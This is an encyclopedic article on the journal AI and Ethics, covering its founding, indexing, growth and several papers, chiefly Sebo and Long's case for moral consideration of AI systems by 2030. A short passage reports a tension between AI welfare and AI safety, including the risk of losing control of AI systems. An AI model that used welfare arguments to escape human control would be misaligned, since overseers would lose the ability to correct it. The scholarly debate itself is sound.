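# AI and Ethics: the Springer journal

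## What is AI and Ethics, and who runs it?

*AI and Ethics* is an academic journal about the moral, legal and political questions that artificial intelligence (AI) raises. Its publisher is Springer Nature, one of the largest commercial publishers of research. Its contributors include philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, physicians and people who build AI products. Two AI researchers, John MacIntyre and Larry Medsker, founded the journal and still edit it.

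The journal has no single starting date. The founders dated their opening editorial 17 September 2020, and the first articles appeared online in October. The University of Sunderland's *Exploring the benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a news item about MacIntyre's project, announced the launch on 22 October. dblp's *AI and Ethics, Volume 1*, a contents list in a large open bibliography of computer science, dates the first issue February 2021. Citations of the earliest papers can therefore give either 2020 or 2021. The editorial, for example, went online in October 2020 and fills the first three pages of the February 2021 issue.

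### The founders

MacIntyre was a pro vice-chancellor at the University of Sunderland when the journal began. He had started out in industry, then took a doctorate applying neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the links between many simple units) to engineering problems. Since 1996 he had been editor-in-chief of *Neural Computing and Applications*, a Springer journal of applied AI. Medsker, the co-editor-in-chief, was then at George Washington University. He came from physics and computer science and had worked on systems that combine neural networks with other techniques. Over two decades his interests had moved towards the effects of AI on people and society, and he was public policy officer of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. MacIntyre and Medsker signed the opening editorial with Rachel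 Moriarty, the publishing editor, whose job is to connect a journal's academic editors with the publisher's staff.

The three founders knew each other from *Neural Computing and Applications*. That journal was receiving more papers every year, on a widening range of uses, and while running it they came to think that the ethics of the technology needed its own journal. By their account, it took at least five years to turn the idea into a journal. The founders came to ethics from engineering, and the contents still reflect that. The February 2024 issue has a paper on removing snow from camera images as well as one on the European Union's AI Act.

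In May 2026, AI and Ethics still listed MacIntyre and Medsker as its editors-in-chief, though Medsker has changed universities. AIhub's early 2026 profile, *Larry Medsker*, describes him as a research professor at the University of Vermont with an affiliation at George Mason University.

### What they set out to do

The opening editorial, *Past the tipping point?*, argues that neural networks were a clever technique without a clear use in the 1990s, but that by 2020 almost every industry used AI and nobody could avoid its effects. Earlier technologies had also done harm as well as good (the printing press put copyists out of work), it argues, but AI was spreading much faster. It concludes that AI developers had to stop and ask a question they had been able to put off: "does the fact that we CAN do something, mean that we SHOULD?"

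The editors, MacIntyre, Medsker and Moriarty, took genetics as their precedent. After scientists learned to edit genes and to work on human embryos, people around the world argued about whether, when and how to use those techniques. Some of the resulting rules came from the scientists themselves. In their editorial, the editors called for an urgent debate about AI on the same scale, with the journal as one of the places to hold it. They did not say which uses of AI they thought wrong, propose any rules, or set out a position for the journal.

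The journal is intended for academics, commercial developers, users of AI, people who draft regulations, lawmakers and the public. The editors wrote that a journal about ethical AI had to meet a higher standard than other journals. They applied this first to the editorial board, which they promised to make diverse in gender, race, ethnicity, disability, age, expertise and geography. About 100 people had joined the board by the launch, according to the University of Sunderland.

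The editorial briefly covers the danger to humanity. The editors cite Elon Musk's description of AI as the "greatest existential threat" to the species and note that he builds AI anyway. They mention that Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had misgivings too, and that other people see no need to worry. Later they list what is at stake: the future of work, privacy, freedom, fairness, "and perhaps our very existence".

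The journal's official remit doesn't mention that last item. AI and Ethics' *Aims and scope* says the journal will address deliberate and accidental misuse of the research it prints, and gives as examples weaponisation, bias in face recognition systems, and discrimination by race and gender. Its list of 36 relevant subject areas runs from agricultural economics to theology and includes autonomous weapons and the military, but not AI safety, alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human intentions or values) or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Papers on these topics are not excluded, because the list is expressly open-ended and the remit also covers where AI "may lead in the future". But prospective authors who read the list will think the journal is about present harms, regulation and public policy, which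 probably affects what they submit.

### The 2021 statement on intellectual freedom

Within months of the first issue, part of the board took a public stand on a dispute in the field. Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher known for her work on discrimination by AI systems, had lost her job at Google in December 2020. By the middle of that month, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling her departure "unprecedented research censorship" (MIT Technology Review, 2020). In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, another of its AI ethics researchers. Google employees then asked the US Congress to strengthen legal protections for AI researchers who speak out (VentureBeat, *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*).

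The journal's response came in its second issue, dated May 2021. In *Towards intellectual freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community*, Ebell, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2021) said the Gebru and Mitchell cases had prompted the paper, and argued for the protection and freedom of AI ethics researchers. The seventeen authors included MacIntyre and Medsker. They described the difficult relations between corporate interests and the early years of the field, and noted that universities also have duties and conflicts of interest that affect what a researcher can say. While the employees at Google had turned to legislators, Ebell and colleagues proposed ways for researchers to support one another collectively. They singled out colleagues from marginalised groups, who may find it harder to speak up and to get their work noticed. They also offered the paper and its bibliography as a resource for others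 making the same case.

Only seventeen of the board's roughly one hundred members signed the paper, so it is best read as the view of a group within the board. Still, both editors-in-chief signed it, in their own journal, against one of the largest employers in the field.

### How an article reaches print

At its launch, the journal published peer-reviewed original research and what the founders called "thought leadership" articles, written by members of the editorial board. The first issue drew on the board, and five of the twelve papers that follow the editorial have an author who later signed the statement on intellectual freedom. Several early papers are short essays of four to seven pages, so it is worth checking which kind a paper is before citing it.

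The journal still publishes a broad range of formats. Explore AI Ethics' *AI and Ethics*, a notice for prospective authors and readers, mentions original research, reviews, opinion pieces and commentaries. The 2025 volume also has book reviews, and one article on the removal of hate speech by AI is followed directly by another scholar's commentary. The journal has published such exchanges since its first year. In August 2021 John Danaher and Sven Nyholm published a paper on whether automation deprives people of achievement at work, and Daniel Tigard's reply appeared in the next issue.

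In May 2026, AI and Ethics listed a median time to first decision of four days. Outside reviewers can hardly assess a paper that quickly, so the editors alone must make the first decision on at least half of all submissions. Presumably most of those decisions are rejections. The median does not show how long a paper takes once it goes out to reviewers.

An accepted article goes on the journal's website at once and joins an issue later, a practice publishers call online-first publication. The wait can exceed a year, so the same paper may be dated 2023 in one bibliography and 2025 in another. The Max Planck Digital Library (MPDL), in its entry *AI and Ethics*, classes the journal as hybrid open access. In a hybrid journal, some articles are free to everyone, normally because the author's institution or funder has covered a fee, and the rest require a subscription. The free articles carry a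 CC BY licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse the text if they credit the author. The subscription requirement is slightly at odds with the founders' wish to reach the public, who will seldom have a subscription.

Many papers come in through topical collections, in which guest editors gather articles on one theme. The journal publishes a call for each collection, often with a deadline. Calls from around 2023, listed in AI and Ethics' *Journal updates*, covered the EU's AI Act, the effects of AI on children, AI agents that learn and adapt, inclusive design, and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), which had two collections. One of them, "Exploring the Mutations of Society in the Era of Generative AI", had ten guest editors and a deadline of 1 July 2024. The February 2025 issue was named after it.

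Guest editors filled a little over a third of the journal's items in 2024, with three collections accounting for 44 of 123. AI and Ethics' *Volumes and issues* shows that the February issue was a topical one on evaluating whether AI is trustworthy, and the August issue was one on AI hype. In November, a collection on diversity and inclusion took up the first 54 pages, followed by regular papers. A single successful call for papers can therefore shift the journal's apparent focus in a given year.

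### Growth

The journal has grown quickly. The table counts everything in the contents lists except corrections, so it includes editorials, reviews and opinion pieces along with research articles.

| Volume | Issues counted | Items | Average per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | 4 (full year) | 60 | 15 |
| 4 (2024) | 4 (full year) | 123 | 31 |
| 5 (2025) | 4 (February to August) | 302 | 76 |

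The journal's output doubled between its first and fourth volumes, according to a comparison with dblp's *AI and Ethics, Volume 4*. It then jumped in 2025, when the journal went from four issues a year to one every two months and the issues became much longer. dblp's *AI and Ethics, Volume 5* lists 58 and 74 items in the first two issues of that year, a total of 132, which is more than the journal published in all of 2024. By August, the page numbers had passed 4,400, compared with 617 at the end of the first volume.

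Some of this growth is probably backlog. Accepted papers wait online for a place in an issue, so bigger and more frequent issues include papers accepted earlier, and the number accepted each year will have risen more smoothly than the table suggests. Some of the growth is surely due to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. Six of the 58 items in the February 2025 issue have its name in the title.

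The queue does not explain all of the growth, because 2026 has been larger again. That year the journal replaced continuous page numbers with a number for each article. In January, dblp's *AI and Ethics, Volume 6* already listed 89 entries for the February issue, including one correction. Researchr, another bibliographic site, lists a paper in the April issue as number 223. If the numbers run without gaps, the first two issues of 2026 contain at least two-thirds more items than the first two of 2025.

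## What standing does the journal have, and which papers have been influential?

*AI and Ethics* has a large readership but no impact factor, the citation score that many universities use to rank journals. In May 2026, its own page did not list it as indexed in Scopus or Web of Science, the two databases that matter most in formal research evaluations. A few of its papers have still become standard references on their subjects.

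### Indexing and the impact factor

A journal is indexed when a database includes its articles. Google Scholar includes almost anything that looks like research. Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, and Web of Science, owned by the data company Clarivate, cover only selected journals. Many universities and funders treat selection as a sign that a journal meets basic standards.

Clarivate calculates impact factors from the Web of Science database, so only journals in that database receive one. A journal's impact factor for a given year is the number of citations that its articles from the previous two years received that year, divided by the number of those articles. Suppose a journal published 100 articles in 2023 and 140 in 2024, and those articles received 720 citations in 2025. Its impact factor for 2025 is 720 / 240 = 3.0.

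Hiring committees and funders like the impact factor because it is quick to check and they cannot read everything an applicant has written. It is a poor guide to any single article, since a handful of heavily cited papers can lift the average. Its two-year window also leaves out slow or lasting influence. A paper from 2021 counts only towards the impact factors for 2022 and 2023.

In May 2026 AI and Ethics listed 19 services that cover it, three more than in 2024. Several don't indicate quality, such as Baidu, which is a search engine, and CLOCKSS and Portico, which keep copies of articles in case a publisher disappears. INSPEC, ANVUR and the Norwegian Register are better evidence of its standing. INSPEC, one of the recent additions, is a database for physics, engineering and computing. ANVUR is the Italian agency that evaluates universities and research. The Norwegian Register shows which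 journals Norway recognises as academic and assigns each a level.

The levels affect how Norwegian institutions credit their researchers. According to Østfold University College's *Select and register publication channels*, level 1 journals earn the standard publication points and account for about 80 per cent of publications. Level 2 includes the most prestigious journals and earns extra points. Level 0 journals are not approved, and the college tells its researchers to avoid them. The Norwegian Register's *Criteria for level 1* require, among other things, an academic editorial board, external peer review and a national or international range of authors. The page for *AI and Ethics* doesn't give the journal's level, and the listing alone does not prove approval because the scale includes a level for unapproved journals.

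Any impact factor for *AI and Ethics* on a third-party website deserves suspicion. The journal's page shows none, so the number must come from other data or from guesswork. Different data can produce a different result even with the same formula. Journal Metrics, a site that scores journals, uses much the same formula as the impact factor but applies it to OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and presents the result as its own score. It gives *AI & Society*, an older Springer journal, a 2026 score of 4.4, whereas that journal's official impact factor for 2023 was 2.9. The difference in years may explain some of the gap, but the two scores also come from databases that count different citations.

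### Comparison with similar journals

Springer also publishes the two most comparable journals, AI & Society, which dates from 1987, and Ethics and Information Technology, which connects moral philosophy with computing. The table compares their figures with those AI and Ethics published in 2024.

| Journal | Downloads in 2023 | Median time to first decision | Impact factor | In Scopus and Web of Science? |
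|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Ethics | 949,878 | 9 days | None | No |
| AI & Society | 1,550,634 | 9 days | 2.9 (2023) | Yes |
| Ethics and Information Technology | 636,106 | 20 days | 3.6 (2022) | Yes |

In its third year, *AI and Ethics* had about 50% more downloads than *Ethics and Information Technology*. By 2025 its downloads had more than doubled, to 2.1 million. *Philosophy & Technology*, another established Springer journal, reported 1.5 million for the same year. Readers clearly find the journal, but its output also grew rapidly, giving them far more to download, and a download doesn't show that anyone thought the article was good.

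The two older journals also have a CiteScore, Scopus's citation average over four years. TU Dresden's library record for *AI & society* lists a score of 10.9 for 2025, and the page for *Ethics and Information Technology* on LetPub, a company that sells services to authors, lists 10.6. These scores look high beside the impact factors only because they are calculated differently. *AI and Ethics* has no CiteScore because it is not in Scopus.

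The median time to a first decision at *AI and Ethics* was nine days in 2024 and later fell to four. Neither figure is a good measure of how long peer review takes, because early rejections pull the median down. If editors reject 60 of 100 submissions within four days and send the other 40 to reviewers, the median will be four days or less however long the reviewers take.

Journals that publish more detail report much longer waits for papers that go out to review. HKS Misinformation Review's *About our Numbers* gives nine days to a first decision in 2024, but 42 days to a first decision after review. The editor of a Wiley journal, writing in Information Matters, put the averages at about 15 days for initial rejections and 80 for papers that went through a full round of review. *AI & Society* had the same nine-day median time to first decision as *AI and Ethics*, but Journal Metrics calculates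 a median of 196 days to acceptance, based on 35 articles from 2024 and 2025.

The fall from nine days to four may simply mean that the editors reject more papers before peer review. Meijer and Webster (2026), in *An Explosion of Submissions*, report that submissions to their own journal, *Information Polity*, have more than doubled since 2023, and ask whether AI is the cause. They describe a rapid rise across all academic disciplines, so a journal about AI has probably seen one too.

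Scholars have published very little about the quality of *AI and Ethics* as a journal. It has no well-known retraction, but that is only mildly reassuring because the journal is young and retractions often come years after publication. For now, the best evidence of its standing beyond the usage figures is what other people have done with its papers.

### "Sustainable AI"

In *Sustainable AI* (2021), Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist at the University of Bonn, argued that people who promote AI as a remedy for environmental problems were ignoring the harm AI itself does to the environment. She called for a "third wave" of AI ethics to address that harm. In her account, the first wave dealt with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) and amounted to "the ethics of fanciful scenarios of robot uprisings". The second took up practical problems such as bias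 and systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

Van Wynsberghe's main contribution is to distinguish "AI for sustainability", which means using AI towards goals such as affordable clean energy, from "the sustainability of AI", which concerns the energy, carbon emissions and infrastructure that AI systems require. She thought that AI for sustainability already had plenty of support, while research on the sustainability of AI lacked funding and attention. She also held that AI for sustainability cannot succeed unless people deal with the sustainability of AI at the same time. For instance, a system that helps a city save electricity may take more electricity to build than it ever saves.

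The figures in the paper come from other researchers. One study estimated that developing a single language model could emit about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as five cars over their lifetimes. That estimate included an automated search through many model designs, so it overstates the emissions of an ordinary training run. Another estimated that AlphaGo Zero, Google's program for playing the board game Go, produced 96 tonnes of emissions over 40 days of training. Van Wynsberghe acknowledged that few such studies existed and asked for more.

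She wanted governments to require carbon reports for all training and tuning of AI systems (tuning adapts an existing model to a new task). Developers would use software that predicts the emissions of a training run, so they could stop it if the emissions were too high. Public and private institutions would also use a "proportionality framework" to judge whether a task is worth the environmental damage. She argued that tuning a large language model to screen job applicants would fail this test, because it does too much damage for a use that is minor and ethically doubtful.

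The paper does not explain how to weigh a task's value against a tonne of carbon, which is the hard part of any such test. Its reporting rule also omits the energy systems consume in everyday use, although van Wynsberghe's definition of sustainable AI covers the whole life cycle. These gaps are easier to excuse because the paper is short and the journal classed it as an opinion paper. The journal accepted it ten days after receiving it.

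The distinction caught on, and in May 2026 the research tool Paperguide counted 823 citations of van Wynsberghe's paper, though counts on such sites are approximate. Waelen and van Wynsberghe (2025), in *Considering the social and economic sustainability of AI*, took up two themes that the original had largely set aside. *The Problem of Sustainable AI*, a critical essay on the Weizenbaum Institute's journal site, argues that enthusiasm for sustainable AI co-opts genuine climate solutions and creates an illusion of progress. It is mostly about using AI against climate change, which van Wynsberghe also considered inadequate by itself. But she hoped to reform how AI is developed, while the essay concludes that a climate-friendly future needs a different path. It is unclear how far governments have drawn on her proposals.

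### "Auditing large language models"

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) examines how independent auditors should check the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most earlier AI audits looked at one application, such as a recruitment tool, and compared it with the rules for its sector. That doesn't work well for a large language model, because one company trains the model and many others adapt it to their own purposes. Auditors who look at only one product may miss a flaw that every product built on the model shares, but they can't tell from the model alone how people will use it.

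The authors therefore proposed three kinds of audit.

| Audit | What auditors examine | Access they need | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's procedures, incentives and risk management | Staff, facilities, internal documents and training data | The provider's management and directors |
| Model | The LLM's abilities and limits before release | The model's parameters and its training data | The provider and companies that build on the model |
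| Application | A product's purpose, legality and effects, before and after launch | Often just inputs, outputs and public information | The public, at least in summary |

In a model audit, auditors would test at least how well the LLM performs, how it handles unexpected input, how easily someone could extract private data from it, and how truthful it is. They might measure truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions across 38 subjects that produces a percentage score. Mökander and colleagues concede that a model with a good score could still give false answers in a specialised field.

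The paper's central claim is that the audits work only in combination. Suppose a company uses another firm's LLM to build a tool for screening job applicants, and model auditors have found that the LLM performs poorly for some social groups. The application auditors would check whether the tool's designers had allowed for that weakness, and whether the LLM's provider permits this use. After launch, they would monitor the tool's effects and pass the records to the provider, which would use them to improve the model and update its documentation. The governance auditors would check that the provider had a procedure for doing this. No single audit could settle whether the tool discriminates unjustly, since that depends on the country and the setting as well as on the model.

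Mökander and colleagues wanted governance and model audits to be compulsory for every company that develops and distributes LLMs, with application audits used more selectively. They left open who should carry out the audits and how to make companies act on the results, which is a serious gap. In their scheme, governance reports usually stay private and the provider decides whether to follow the recommendations, so a company could complete the process and change very little. They also admitted that a test may not measure the quality it is named for, and that a measure loses its value once developers aim for high scores.

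Awesome LLM Papers, an online reading list, showed 104 citations for the paper by Mökander and colleagues in August 2025. This count is also rough, and it can't be reliably compared with van Wynsberghe's because the sources and dates differ. The Eticas Foundation, which works on algorithmic auditing, cites the paper in a text that calls for involving the people an AI system affects. The paper's influence on law is harder to show. The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems after launch, much as the paper recommends, but that requirement was already in the draft Act, and the paper cites it as a precedent.

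### "How to design an AI ethics board"

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2024), whose lead author also co-wrote the auditing paper, considers how a company could set up a group to advise and monitor its directors on ethical questions. Two failures show why the design matters. Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. At Axon, which makes police equipment, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned when the company announced plans for taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them first.

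The paper centres on five choices, beginning with the board's responsibilities. A board might advise on strategy, interpret the company's principles, take measures against extreme risks or help to choose the company's directors. It might also review new models before release, which the paper describes as one of the most important chances to prevent harm. For example, the board could recommend offering a model through an online service instead of publishing it, so that the company can vet users and cut off those who misuse it.

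The next choice is legal structure. An external board is more independent and can bind the company by contract. An internal board gets information more easily and understands the company better, but management can dismiss its members or close the board. The paper gives Google's dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell as an example of that danger.

They suggest that a special committee choose the board's initial members, because a bad start can destroy a board. The board should then appoint its own new members, so that the company cannot gradually steer it. Nobody should be able to remove members for their decisions.

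Voting rules can also determine whether a board reduces risk. If a decision needs too large a majority, the board will tend to do nothing, and if only the company can call a meeting, the board may be unable to respond to an emergency. The board's decisions may also be unenforceable, because a company that breaks a contract with its board will typically owe compensation but will not have to do what the board decided. Rights attached to shares are stronger. The authors praise the AI company Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors and eventually a majority.

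Finally, a board needs money and information. A company that funds its board directly can pressure it, so the authors prefer arrangements like Meta's, in which the company pays several years in advance into a trust that supports its Oversight Board. They also warn that a company can hide important facts in long documents, and advise boards to check management's claims with employees, internal auditors and outside experts.

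Schuett, Reuel and Carlier justify ethics boards as an extra safety net where the stakes are high, not as essential, and accept that most boards support or duplicate work that other parts of a company could do. Their evidence comes from a small number of existing boards, and they have no measure of whether any of these reduced harm. It is unclear whether any company has used the paper to design a board, since the arrangements they praise at Anthropic and Meta already existed. They also point out the biggest obstacle, which is that few companies will agree to create the boards most likely to restrain them.

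## What do Sebo and Long argue in "Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030"?

In *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030*, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long (2023) argue that people will owe some AI systems moral consideration by the end of the decade. Giving a being moral consideration means giving its interests some weight, for its own sake, when deciding what to do. Both are philosophers. Sebo, at New York University, has also written about what people owe to animals, and the paper draws a good deal on that debate. Long was then at the same university and at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The journal accepted the paper in October 2023, published it online that December, and included it in an issue in February 2025.

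The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans have a duty to extend moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance, given the evidence, of being conscious.
2. Some AI systems have a non-negligible chance of being conscious by 2030.
3. So humans have a duty to extend moral consideration to some AI systems by 2030.

Sebo and Long add that people should start preparing now, because societies tend to change more slowly than technology.

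Sebo and Long use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience of any kind, however unlike a human's. They assume without argument that conscious beings merit moral consideration. Many philosophers would object that only sentient beings do, meaning those that can have experiences that feel good or bad. Sebo and Long answer that consciousness is probably the harder step for an AI system, so one that became conscious could probably become sentient too. They leave defending that claim to later work.

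### The one-in-a-thousand threshold

The first premise applies an ordinary view about risk. Most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone, but driving drunk is still wrong because of the small chance of an accident. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh such risks. Under one version of the precautionary principle, people should assume the harm will happen and ask whether the benefits of the action outweigh it. Under the expected value principle, they should multiply the harm by its probability. Sebo and Long do not choose between the two principles, since both give the risk some weight.

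Sebo and Long set the threshold for a non-negligible chance at one in a thousand. Philosophers who think people may ignore tiny risks generally put the cut-off between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion. A higher cut-off excludes more beings, so one in a thousand favours the sceptic. They think the right threshold is much lower than one in a thousand and the chance of AI consciousness by 2030 is much higher.

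The duty is to treat a being as having moral standing, even though it may not have it. If an AI system with a small chance of consciousness turns out to feel nothing, it never had moral standing, and the people who treated it as if it did made a reasonable mistake. The duty also leaves open how much weight the system's interests should get.

Not every action towards such a being matters, either. Suppose a system has a 1/40 chance of having moral standing, and an action has a 1/40 chance of harming it if it does. The chance that the action harms a being with moral standing is then 1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600, which is below the threshold. People could ignore that harm, but only after working out how likely it was.

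Applying the threshold to actions in this way has an awkward consequence that Sebo and Long do not discuss. If a system's chance of moral standing is exactly one in a thousand, only an action that is certain to harm it reaches the threshold. We would then owe such a system little more than checking whether our actions meet that condition.

### Twelve proposed conditions for consciousness

For the second premise, Sebo and Long review a dozen conditions that theorists have proposed for consciousness. The two most demanding are biological. On the substrate view, only carbon-based matter can be conscious. On the function view, consciousness requires something that only living tissue can do at present, such as metabolism or the synchronised electrical rhythms of a nervous system. They think the first view is very likely false and the second is no more likely to be true than false. In their estimate,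 they assume that either view, if true, would rule out conscious AI by 2030, although new kinds of hardware might eventually satisfy the function view.

Eight conditions are moderately demanding. Two of them are embodiment (having a body) and grounded perception (perceiving objects in an environment). Robots already meet both, and a virtual body in a virtual world may be enough. Self-awareness and agency (setting and pursuing goals in a self-directed way) are harder to meet, but Sebo and Long saw early signs of both in the language models of 2023.

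The other four come from scientific theories of consciousness:

- A global workspace is a mechanism that broadcasts information throughout a system, so that all its parts can use it.
- Higher-order representation means that a system represents its own mental states.
- Recurrent processing means that signals travel in feedback loops.
- An attention schema is a system's model of its own attention, which helps to control that attention.

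The last two conditions are easy to meet, and supporters of each think it is enough for consciousness. One is information processing of any kind. The other is a simple form of representation, which a robot might have if it could perceive objects and act on those perceptions after the objects had gone. Sebo and Long think there is at least a one in a thousand chance that one of these views is correct and that AI systems meet its condition now or will soon. That estimate alone would establish the second premise, but they offer little support for the estimate beyond the need for humility and a 2020 survey in which about 14% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a fundamental property of matter.

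### The estimate

Sebo and Long then show how sceptical a person can be and still reach one in a thousand. For each condition, they multiply the chance that it is necessary for consciousness by the chance that, if it is, no AI system will meet it by 2030, which gives the chance that the condition is a barrier. For recurrent processing, this is 70% × 80% = 56%, which leaves a 44% chance that it is not a barrier. They then multiply the "not a barrier" chances for all the conditions together. The last column of the table shows the running product.

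| Condition | Necessary | Unmet by 2030 | Barrier | Chance of no barrier so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological substrate or function | 80% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Embodiment | 70% | 10% | 7% | 18.6% |
| Grounded perception | 70% | 10% | 7% | 17.3% |
| Self-awareness | 70% | 70% | 49% | 8.8% |
| Agency | 70% | 70% | 49% | 4.5% |
| Global workspace | 70% | 70% | 49% | 2.3% |
| Higher-order representation | 70% | 70% | 49% | 1.2% |
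| Recurrent processing | 70% | 80% | 56% | 0.51% |
| Attention schema | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 0.32% |
| X factor | 75% | 90% | 67.5% | 0.105% |

The X factor stands for anything the list has missed that would make conscious AI less likely. Sebo and Long stress that the percentages are illustrative and reflect more scepticism than they hold themselves.

The result is so close to the threshold of one in a thousand that small changes matter. If the biological barrier rises from 80% to 81%, the total falls just below it, to 0.099%. At 99% the total is about 1 in 19,000, and for anyone certain of the biological view it is zero. A reader who shares all the table's other doubts can therefore avoid the conclusion with one more percentage point of doubt, which is hardly the "extremely bold" position that Sebo and Long say their opponents must take. But the table's figures are already generous to those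 opponents. With the biological barrier at 50%, which is nearer Sebo and Long's own view, the total is 0.26%.

Some of the percentages also look dated. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) describe AI agents that pursue complex tasks over long periods, directing themselves to a degree that would have seemed fanciful a few years earlier. They do not call these agents autonomous in a philosophical sense. If the chance that AI fails the agency condition drops from 70% to 10%, the total rises to 0.19%.

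The most important assumption is that the conditions are independent, which Sebo and Long admit is very likely false. For example, a system with a global workspace might be less likely to have recurrent processing, which would lower the overall probability. But they think the conditions are at least as likely to support one another, since the human brain meets all of them. The philosopher David Chalmers did a similar calculation for the language models of the time in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023). Chalmers gave each of six possible obstacles at least a one-in-three chance of ruling out consciousness, which left a chance of less than one in ten that the models were conscious, and noted that dependence between the obstacles would raise that figure somewhat.

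If the conditions are not assumed to be independent, the table's percentages are compatible with any total from zero to 20%. The total is 20% if, whenever the biological condition is not a barrier, none of the others is either. Sebo and Long say that self-awareness and higher-order representation overlap, and counting them as one condition nearly doubles the total, to 0.2%.

Treating the conditions as independent also makes it implausibly unlikely that information processing alone is enough for consciousness. If it is enough, none of the other conditions is necessary, and on the table's percentages the chance of that is only about 1 in 183,000. But views about the conditions tend to be linked, since a person who accepts an undemanding theory of consciousness rejects most of them at once. Multiplying the percentages therefore probably makes the total too low.

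The list is incomplete. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, includes several that Sebo and Long don't discuss, such as that consciousness needs analogue processing or depends on quantum effects. The X factor already cuts the total by two-thirds to allow for omissions. One more independent condition with a 50% chance of being a barrier would halve the result to about 0.05%.

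Expert estimates are far above the threshold. Caviola and Saad asked 67 specialists in AI, philosophy and forecasting about computers with subjective experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a median estimate of 90% that such computers are possible in principle, and *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that the same specialists gave a 20% chance that they will be created by 2030. These are opinions, and people who agree to answer such a survey may take the idea more seriously than most, but the second premise would hold even if the 20% median were 100 times too high.

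### False positives and AI safety

Sebo and Long spend the most time on the objection that caution can also do harm. People who mistake an object for a being with experiences (a false positive) might sacrifice their own interests, or those of animals, for its sake. There may eventually be far more digital minds than biological ones, so the sacrifice could be very large. Caution also conflicts with AI safety, since protecting people from AI seems to require more control over AI systems and protecting the systems from people seems to require less. If AI could cause human extinction, giving it the benefit of the doubt could be dangerous.

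*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes similar worries to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who adds that users who falsely believe an AI is conscious can become vulnerable to exploitation and distress.

Sebo and Long accept that both kinds of error are serious, but suspect that false negatives are worse. People have often denied that animals have minds, partly because it was convenient, and they will have the same incentive with AI. Sebo and Long also argue that treating someone as a thing is usually worse than the opposite error.

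Sebo and Long propose a practical compromise that excludes beings with a negligible chance of consciousness and allows discounted weight for the rest. A system with a 10% chance of mattering would get 10% of the weight it would otherwise get, adjusted further for how much welfare it could have. People may also look after themselves, because they have a right to and because they can't help others otherwise. Sebo and Long also look for policies that benefit both people and AI systems. AI systems learn from records of human behaviour, so a society that oppresses AI might teach them to oppress people.

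In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) criticise similar claims in Sebo's later book, *The Moral Circle*, and in Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*. They argue that nobody can say which error tends to be worse without knowing how often each occurs and how much harm it does, both of which depend on the disputed science. They also doubt that Sebo's principles justify such moderate advice. They imagine a planet covered in server farms that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AI minds. Discounting by probability still leaves the equivalent of a trillion minds, more than a hundred times the human population. One reviewer is tempted to conclude that humans do not deserve their usual priority, while the other would rather change the principles.

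Later papers also cast doubt on the hope for policies that suit both sides. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. Long and Sebo returned to the problem in a 2025 paper with Toni Sims. According to MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, that paper identifies a structural tension between safety and welfare, which is a less hopeful view than the 2023 paper offered.

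### Other critics

Most of the other criticism addresses the general case for caution about AI consciousness, but it also applies to this paper. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects the second premise, putting the chance of AI consciousness near zero because it ties consciousness to life. On that view, the cautious policy is to keep a firm line between living things and machines that imitate them. But rejecting the premise requires a chance below 0.1%, and someone relying only on the theory that consciousness requires life would need to be almost certain of it, even though it is disputed.

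*A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI can suffer. It holds that, until there is compelling evidence, researchers should presume that AI is not conscious and not worry about harming it. Sebo and Long's paper already contains the reply that not knowing whether a system is conscious does not make the chance of consciousness negligible. They would ask why this risk should need compelling evidence when other serious risks do not.

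McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects to any policy that depends on a probability threshold, because the margins of error are too wide for anyone to say with confidence whether a system is above or below it. The table's percentages, for example, allow anything from zero to 20%. McClelland would ask instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so biologists can rule out colour experience in them without deciding whether they are conscious. In the same way, researchers might rule out suffering in some AI systems. This approach is more promising than refining the table, although it would not settle what people owe to a system that does have states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious.

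Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the focus on sentience is a mistake. On the political philosopher John Rawls's account, a person is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that an AI could have both without feeling anything, though they don't think any current system does. Their argument would widen Sebo and Long's conclusion more than refute it. In the 2023 paper, Sebo and Long allowed that moral standing may have bases other than sentience, and they expected that counting these would raise the chance that AI has it.

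### Related papers in the journal

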